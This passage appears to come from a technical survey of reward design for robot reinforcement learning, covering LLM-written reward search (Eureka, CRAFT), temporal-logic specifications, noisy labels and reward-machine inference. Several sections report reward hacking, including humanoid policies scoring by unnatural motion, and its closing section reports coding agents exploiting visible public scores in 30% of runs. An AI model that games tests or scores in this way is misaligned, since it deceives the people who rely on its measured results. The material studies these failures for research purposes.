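The researchers who designed the benchmark tasks also wrote the human rewards in this comparison. The learning algorithm's settings suited those rewards, which gave them an advantage. But Eureka could train up to 80 policies per search, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for up to 400 policies in total. Eureka also selected rewards using the same measure that decided the comparison, while the human rewards were fixed in advance. So the experiment doesn't show how Eureka would compare with an engineer who had the same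 measure and 400 training runs. A search of this size was feasible only because the simulator ran on graphics processors, which can make policy learning up to a thousand times faster.

In another test, Eureka started from the human-written rewards and improved them on every task tried. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are worse at combining them.

### CRAFT and coordination between robots

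*CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) divides a task for several robots into stages before any rewards are written. To lift a pot with two arms, for example, the arms might first approach the handles, then grasp them and lift together. A language model writes a reward for each stage, and a vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, decides whether the trained policy has passed. If not, another model uses the learning curves to suggest changes to the reward. In one case, the arms kept the pot level but barely raised it. The system increased the weight on lifting from 80 to 200 and halved the weight on balance, and the next policy passed.

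| Reward | Pass a gate (%) | Climb a seesaw (%) | Lift a pot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied with the environment | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Eureka, 9 policies | **83.3** | 15.0 | 41.3 |
| CRAFT's final reward, no stages | 15.0 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| CRAFT | 78.3 | **59.3** | **94.7** |

The stages clearly help, because the same final rewards achieved much less without them. The comparison with Eureka is less certain. Choi and colleagues cut Eureka's search from 80 policies to 9 to match CRAFT's budget, but CRAFT can train up to four policies per stage, or 12 for a three-stage task. The percentages are also averages over the best three of five trials, and on the seesaw CRAFT had any success in only three of the five.

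They then ran the gate policy on two real four-legged robots without further training. It succeeded in 65% of 20 runs, compared with 92% for the best policy in simulation. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 43% to 82%. The robots also got their positions from a motion-capture system, which would not be available in most places.

### Comparisons on equal budgets

Many groups have since modified parts of Eureka's loop. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges the rewards in a search tree, so that the system can return to earlier ideas, and reran Eureka with newer and cheaper language models. *EvoNav* (2026), a system for robot navigation, screens rewards before the compute-intensive training by checking whether they rank sample trajectories sensibly, with successes first and collisions last. This automates the preference-order check that Knox and colleagues applied to driving rewards.

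These systems are hard to compare because their papers use different models, tasks and budgets. *MLREF* (2026) gives Eureka and RF-Agent 80 training runs each. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses GPT-6 Astra for a Eureka-style search with only four training runs.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) is the best independent test. It reimplements 14 methods and compares six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. REvolve, which evolves several separate groups of rewards, did best overall. The other five were hard to rank. CARD trained about a tenth as many policies as the other methods and did worse, but by less than the difference in computation would suggest.

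The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices. Only four clearly helped, including judging each policy at the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward, and summarising the feedback. They combined several simple choices into two new methods, ERA-S and ERA-U, which ranked first and second.

| Search | How it ranks rewards | Policies trained per search |
|---|---|---|
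| Eureka (2023) | Benchmark's task measure | Up to 80 |
| CRAFT | Vision-language model's verdict on each stage | Up to 4 per stage |
| Eureka-style search with GPT-6 Astra | Evaluator that the agent builds itself | 4 |
| Eureka, RF-Agent, REvolve, R* and ERA-S in the 2026 comparison | Success flag or hand-written reward | 40 |
| RDA and ERA-U in the 2026 comparison | Vision-language model's rating | 40 |
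| CARD in the 2026 comparison | No ranking, only a check before training | 4 |

Repeated revision seems to matter less than the original Eureka results suggested. Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 rewards beat a single round of 32. In the 2026 comparison, how Eureka divided 16 rewards into rounds made little difference on seven of ten tasks, although a single round did worst on three of the harder ones. Most revisions changed only the weights in a sum of terms.

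### High scores for unwanted behaviour

Only one of the four groups of tasks had the success flag in the last table. On the other three, the methods that ranked rewards by a score used the return under the environment's hand-written reward. The language model never saw this reward, but the search still selected for any faults in it.

The effect was obvious on HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid is supposed to walk or crawl. Nine of 67 filmed policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two controllers by hand that earned about as much by hopping backwards and rocking in place, which showed that the reward itself was at fault. In another task, where a robot was supposed to scratch a patient's arm, one policy scored well but at one point pressed with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

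Across the study, raters judged that the robot had largely completed its task in 75 clips, and 11 of those (15%) looked unnatural. This is the closest figure to a rate of reward hacking in these papers, but it is rough because both raters co-wrote the study and an odd-looking movement may be harmless.

A vision-language model can replace the hand-written reward, but it makes mistakes too. In CRAFT, the model rejected all 23 failed policies but also five of the 12 successful ones. In the 2026 comparison, the model's ratings of high-scoring policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for human raters. Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of that difference. Still, a search has to choose among its best policies, and the model was least reliable on those. Contact force is also hard to see in a video.

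A person can catch some of these problems. Ma and colleagues had someone watch a running humanoid and describe what to improve, without using the speed measure. The resulting policy was slower but had a safer, more stable gait, and most of the 20 people who compared the two preferred it.

### Overfitting the measure

Even with a correct measure, a search that tries many rewards can give misleading results, because each score depends partly on luck. Suppose 80 rewards all produce policies that succeed half the time, and the search tests each policy on 20 episodes. The top-scoring policy will score about 76% on average, although it is no better than the others.

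Training new policies with the winning reward and testing them again gives an estimate that isn't inflated by selection. Ma and colleagues did this with five new training runs per reward, and *MLREF* does the same after keeping the best of three searches. For ERA-S and ERA-U, the choice of method could have inflated the results, since the researchers had compared 24 configurations on four tasks. The two methods still ranked first and second when the researchers left out every task used during development.

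Retesting on the same measure can't reveal a fault in the measure. If the corridor designer's program checks only that the robot has visited both A and B, a reward that teaches it to visit B first will pass the check every time. A larger search tries more rewards, so it is more likely to find one that exploits such a fault.

### Search without a specification

None of these searches has a guarantee like the one for the acceptance reward. A search shows only that certain policies scored well in the environments where they were tested. The reward may also lack the memory that the task needs. Eureka's prompt forbids the language model from adding inputs to the reward function, so the model cannot write a reward for visiting A and then B unless the environment already records the visit to A.

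If a specification exists, a designer can combine the two approaches by using the probability of satisfying the specification as the measure and having the language model write a potential instead of a complete reward. If the potential takes the automaton's state as an input and is zero at the end of each episode, writing it badly could slow learning but could not change the best policy. However, the search could no longer use rewards that help a limited learner by changing the best policy.

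Search has an advantage on the many tasks that have no specification. REvolve, for example, was designed for tasks like driving, where good behaviour is hard to quantify, and its original version ranks rewards by people's choices between pairs of videos. Similarly, the person who coached the humanoid only had to describe what was wrong with the last gait, without defining a safe one.

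## Errors in the goal, the labels and the automaton

By the theorem about the acceptance reward, a policy's value equals exactly $c$ times its probability of satisfying the specification. But the specification is a formula that someone wrote, the labels come from a program, and the automaton may have been learned from data. If any of these is wrong, the agent gets correctly calculated rewards for the wrong task, and more training makes it better at that task. The measured success rate won't reveal the mistake if the designer calculates it from the same formula, labels and automaton.

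### Formulas for the wrong goal

Suppose the designer wants the corridor robot to visit A and then B, but asks a colleague to make it "visit A and B". The colleague writes $\mathsf{F}A \wedge \mathsf{F}B$, which allows either order. From cell 3, both orders take nine steps and earn the full reward, so the robot may learn either. Now suppose it starts in cell 4 and each move fails with probability 0.1. Going to B first satisfies the formula in 99.6% of episodes, and going to A first in only 88.9%. The best policy for this reward is therefore to go to B first, which leaves no time to return to B after reaching A, so the robot never visits A and then B.

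Even $\mathsf{F}(A \wedge \mathsf{F}B)$ can fail to express the intended task if the regions overlap. If A covered cells 0 to 4 and B covered cells 4 to 6, the robot would complete the task by stepping into cell 4. Requiring B at a strictly later step would hardly help, since the robot could stand in cell 4 for two steps.

A formula also permits everything it doesn't forbid. Suppose the warehouse robot's formula mentions the parcel and the dock but not the loading lane. If the route through the lane takes 20 steps and the route around it takes 30, the returns at $\gamma = 0.99$ are $0.83c$ and $0.75c$, so the robot drives through the lane. Inverse reward design would at least make the agent unsure about the lane, since its designer never mentioned it, but translating the formula into a reward just adds no penalty for driving there.

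### Translating instructions with language models

Many users can't write temporal logic, so researchers have language models translate their instructions. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) tested this on three sets of instructions and counted a translation as correct if software could show it was equivalent to the reference formula.

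| Translator | Robot errands (%) | Nested formulas (%) | Mine rover (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | **91.0** | **74.0** | **97.2** |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |
| Schön and colleagues' classifier | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 80.1 | 52.2 | 83.6 |

The two large models ran once each, in the cloud and without special training. The classifier is small enough to run on a robot. For errands and rover commands, it answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether the robot must avoid some place, and a program assembles the formula from the answers. For nested formulas, it chooses the symbols one level at a time. Its output is always a valid formula but can still have the wrong meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that on a different, apparently harder test, 93.7% of its system's outputs were valid but only 27.8% had the right meaning.

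The best model in the table gets about one errand in eleven and one nested formula in four wrong. The nested formulas come from *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), which found that accuracy falls as the formula and its automaton grow. Instruction length predicted accuracy less consistently, so short instructions are not necessarily translated correctly. According to *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), accuracy also drops severely when the translator must connect the words to facts about a particular environment.

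That benchmark includes example runs that satisfy or violate each goal, and a designer can use such runs to check a translation without reading the formula. In the corridor, the designer could label "A, then B" as a success and "B, then A" as a failure. The formula $\mathsf{F}A \wedge \mathsf{F}B$ accepts both runs, so the check would expose the colleague's mistake before any training. It would not expose the missing loading lane unless someone thought to include a run through it.

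### Goals that are too coarse to learn from

A formula can also be right but give the agent too little guidance. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, which works with algorithms such as DiRL that train one policy for each edge of a task graph. When the policy for an edge succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec samples its runs and tries four changes in turn:

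1. Shrink the target region to the part that successful runs reached, and exclude areas where runs failed from the safe region.
2. Add a waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs.
3. Find a boundary between starting points that led to success and those that led to failure, and keep only the good side.
4. Add a route through another region that is already in the graph.

AutoSpec retrains the edge after each attempt and keeps the first change that works. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run satisfying the refined specification also satisfies the original. They can't guarantee that AutoSpec will find a useful refinement, because the general problem is undecidable.

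They tested most of the changes separately in a building with nine rooms or a similar navigation task:

| Problem | Change | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the target region is a trap | Shrink the target | 15 | 85 |
| The shortest route uses a dangerous passage | Exclude the passage | 30 | 75 |
| The route is too long for one policy | Add a waypoint | 20 | 90 |
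| The goal is unreachable from some starting points | Keep only good starting points | 40 | 80 |

In randomly generated buildings with 100 rooms, the success rate rose from about 20% to 60%, while the average running time grew from 240 to 390 seconds. These gains are large, though each is based on five training runs. The published algorithm keeps a change only if the edge's success rate then exceeds a threshold, which was 99% in all the experiments. None of the changes in the table reached 99%, so the experiments presumably used a looser rule.

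AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from. With a different base algorithm, which spread its exploration over all edges at once, several edges had no successful runs, so AutoSpec could not refine them. The guarantee also covers only the formula as written. If the warehouse formula omits the loading lane, driving through the lane does not count as a failure, so nothing leads AutoSpec to exclude it.

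### False reports from a detector

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) explains that a reward machine describes the structure of a task, while the labelling function determines the actual rewards.

Suppose the corridor robot's camera always recognises A but also wrongly reports "at A" on 5% of the steps it spends elsewhere. Over 12 steps away from A, the probability of at least one false report is

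$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46 .$$

One false report moves the automaton from $q_0$ to $q_1$, and it never moves back. Locking the door to A makes the task impossible, but a robot that goes to B and waits there still earns the reward in 46% of episodes.

With the door open, the damage is smaller but harder to notice. The robot passes through two cells on its way to A, so in about 10% of episodes a false report comes before it arrives. If rewards are discounted, the best policy is to turn round as soon as this happens and go to B. The robot earns the reward in every episode, so the logged success rate is 100%, while the true rate is about 90%.

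Missed visits are easier to fix. If the camera failed to recognise A 5% of the time, the robot could wait there for another reading. It has time for three extra steps, and the camera would miss A on all four readings about six times in a million.

The designer can reduce false alarms by requiring three reports of A in a row, which adds two states to the automaton. The probability of a false "at A" then drops to about 0.1% per episode, but the agent has to spend two extra steps in A. This works only if the errors are independent, because a camera that misclassifies a poster as A will do so on every step that the poster is in view.

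An accurate sensor can still produce many false reports if the event is rare. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give an example with two coffee machines in an office of 108 cells. The sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. If the robot visits every cell once, it can expect 1.98 correct reports of coffee and 1.06 false ones, so a report is right only 65% of the time. (A trained robot spends more time near the coffee machines, so its reports would be more reliable than this.)

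Instead of treating each report as a fact, their method, Prob-IRM, gives the agent a probability for each state of the reward machine. After one report of coffee, the agent might be 65% sure that it has finished the first stage. The method also learns the machine itself:

1. It converts each sensor reading into a probability and samples several plausible label sequences for every run.
2. A logic-learning program looks for a small machine that classifies these sequences correctly as successes, failures or unfinished runs. Each misclassified sequence adds a penalty, and the penalty is low for doubtful sequences, so the program can ignore some of them.
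3. The agent trains with this machine. When a run seems to contradict the machine, the program learns a new one.

Doubtful sequences may be noise or real but rare events. Prob-IRM therefore adds examples generated from the current machine, so that the next machine keeps rare but valid routes. Parac and colleagues report that Prob-IRM performed about as well as methods given a hand-written machine, and better than an agent with a recurrent network.

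This result depends on the assumption that Prob-IRM always receives correct information about whether a run succeeded, for example from a person who judges it. False labels can then introduce errors into the agent's memory but can't earn it a reward. The robot at the locked door has a worse problem because its reward also comes from the faulty labels.

### Labels learned from data or written as formulas

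*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) doesn't assume such a judge. Its agent trains a neural network to predict labels, using a small set of runs in which every state is labelled correctly. Given a new reward machine, the agent calculates its own rewards from the predicted labels. It can learn any task that uses the same labels, including tasks that never occur in the data.

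The same data provides progress signals. For each label $x$, the agent learns a value $V_x(s)$ that estimates how close it is to making $x$ true, and another value for making $x$ false. It combines these with a minimum for "and" and a maximum for "or". If $\varphi$ is the condition for moving from machine state $u$ to $u'$, with reward $r$, the estimated value of the current situation is

$$V(s,u) \approx \max_{u \to u'} V_\varphi(s)\,\big(r + \gamma\, v(u')\big),$$

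where $v(u')$ is a rough value for the next machine state that ignores the environment. The agent uses the result as a shaping potential. The minimum can mislead it, because a robot beside a red circle and a blue triangle seems close to a "red triangle" even if the only one is far away. With correct potential-based shaping, such errors only slow learning, but errors in the predicted labels can change the best policy.

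Li and colleagues tested the agent against the true labels, which it never saw during reinforcement learning. In an image-based grid world, it succeeded almost every time on three tasks with a definite end, including visiting three coloured triangles in order. In a simulated robot environment with drawers and boxes, it learned to hold up a red box for an average of about 1,538 steps, compared with 736 in the best run in the data, but it scored only 0.61 out of 1 on finding and lifting a green box. Without the progress signals, it learned none of the robot tasks.

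One of the alternatives predicted the reward for each complete task directly, without separate labels. In the robot environment, the policy trained on these predictions earned high predicted rewards but almost none under the true labels. Learning small facts and combining them by logic seems to make this kind of reward hacking less likely. Li and colleagues still list ambiguous labels as a risk. A hand-written program supplied the labels in their data, but human annotators would make mistakes.

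When the environment supplies exact measurements, the designer can write the labels as formulas. In *Do It for HER*, a condition for picking up the right parcel is

$$(x-x_o)^2 + (y-y_o)^2 < r^2 \;\wedge\; i = \text{"H123"} \;\wedge\; \text{weight} < 10 ,$$

where the robot is at $(x,y)$, the parcel at $(x_o,y_o)$, and $i$ is the parcel's ID. A general-purpose solver checks this first-order formula on every step and passes the answer to the automaton, so nobody has to program a separate detector. To keep the logic manageable, the method doesn't let such a condition compare a variable's value now with its value on the next step. The designer can't directly limit how much the speed changes, for instance, unless the state records the previous speed.

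This makes the labels easier to inspect and reuse, and removes one source of programming errors, but measurement errors remain and someone still has to choose the radius $r$. If it is too large, the robot gets credit for stopping short of the parcel. A camera image also doesn't contain a "weight" variable, so a robot that relies on vision still needs a detector.

### Inferring the automaton from behaviour

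Prob-IRM learns its reward machine from labelled runs with known outcomes. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) uses only the behaviour of an expert who already performs the task optimally, without labels or rewards.

In the corridor, the expert goes left from cell 3 at the start but right on the way back from A, so these two histories must lead to different states of the automaton. Each such pair rules out some automata. A logic solver then searches for labels and transitions that fit all the pairs, and a further step recovers the rewards.

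However much behaviour the solver observes, it can't recover the labels' names, so it may call A "label 1" or "label 2". It also can't distinguish between tasks that lead to the same behaviour. In the corridor, "A, then B" and "A, then cell 5, then B" are equivalent because every route from A to B passes through cell 5. In a building with a second entrance to B, the two tasks would differ, and a robot that had inferred the longer one might make a pointless detour through cell 5.

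Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ are enough, since longer ones rule out nothing more. Here $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the number of automaton states. For the corridor with at most three automaton states, this length is 63. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so checking them all is usually infeasible.

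The active method instead starts from automata that fit a set of short histories. It searches for pairs of longer histories that about half of these automata send to the same state and half send to different states. It then queries the expert's action after each history. If the actions differ, every automaton that sends both histories to the same state is wrong. If the actions match, the method rules out no automata, because an expert can remember a difference between the histories without acting on it at that point.

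They tested it on a 4 × 4 grid where the expert patrols four rooms in order:

| | All histories | Active method |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 | 13 |
| Pairs of histories that the solver must separate | 414 million | 0.29 million |
| Memory for those pairs | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Average running time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

Both approaches narrowed the candidates to 36, which differed only in the names of their states and labels. With the larger of two sample sizes, the active method did so in 29 of 30 trials. Choosing pairs at random left an average of 378 candidates.

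The method is still far from practical use. It needs the environment's transition probabilities and the expert's exact action probabilities after any history it queries, and the grid has only 16 cells. It also assumes that the expert is optimal, so if the expert has a bad habit that depends on history, the solver will treat the habit as part of the task.

### Faulty final checks

When language models learn to write software, the final reward often comes from unit tests, small programs that run the new code and check its output, but code can pass the tests without doing the task. In *FeatureBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, a task counts as solved if all its tests pass, but the evaluators also search the agent's logs for signs of cheating, such as reading the source code of an installed package. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) measured how often agents exploited a public score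 they could see, while a private score measured their real performance. Of 1,326 runs, 403 (30%) exploited the public score, and 12 of the 13 agents did so at least once. More capable agents did so more often, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The study put agents under pressure from users, so the rate may be lower in ordinary use, and it didn't measure cheating on unit tests during training. But if a training run used such a score as its reward, return redistribution would make the problem worse by giving credit to the steps that exploited it.
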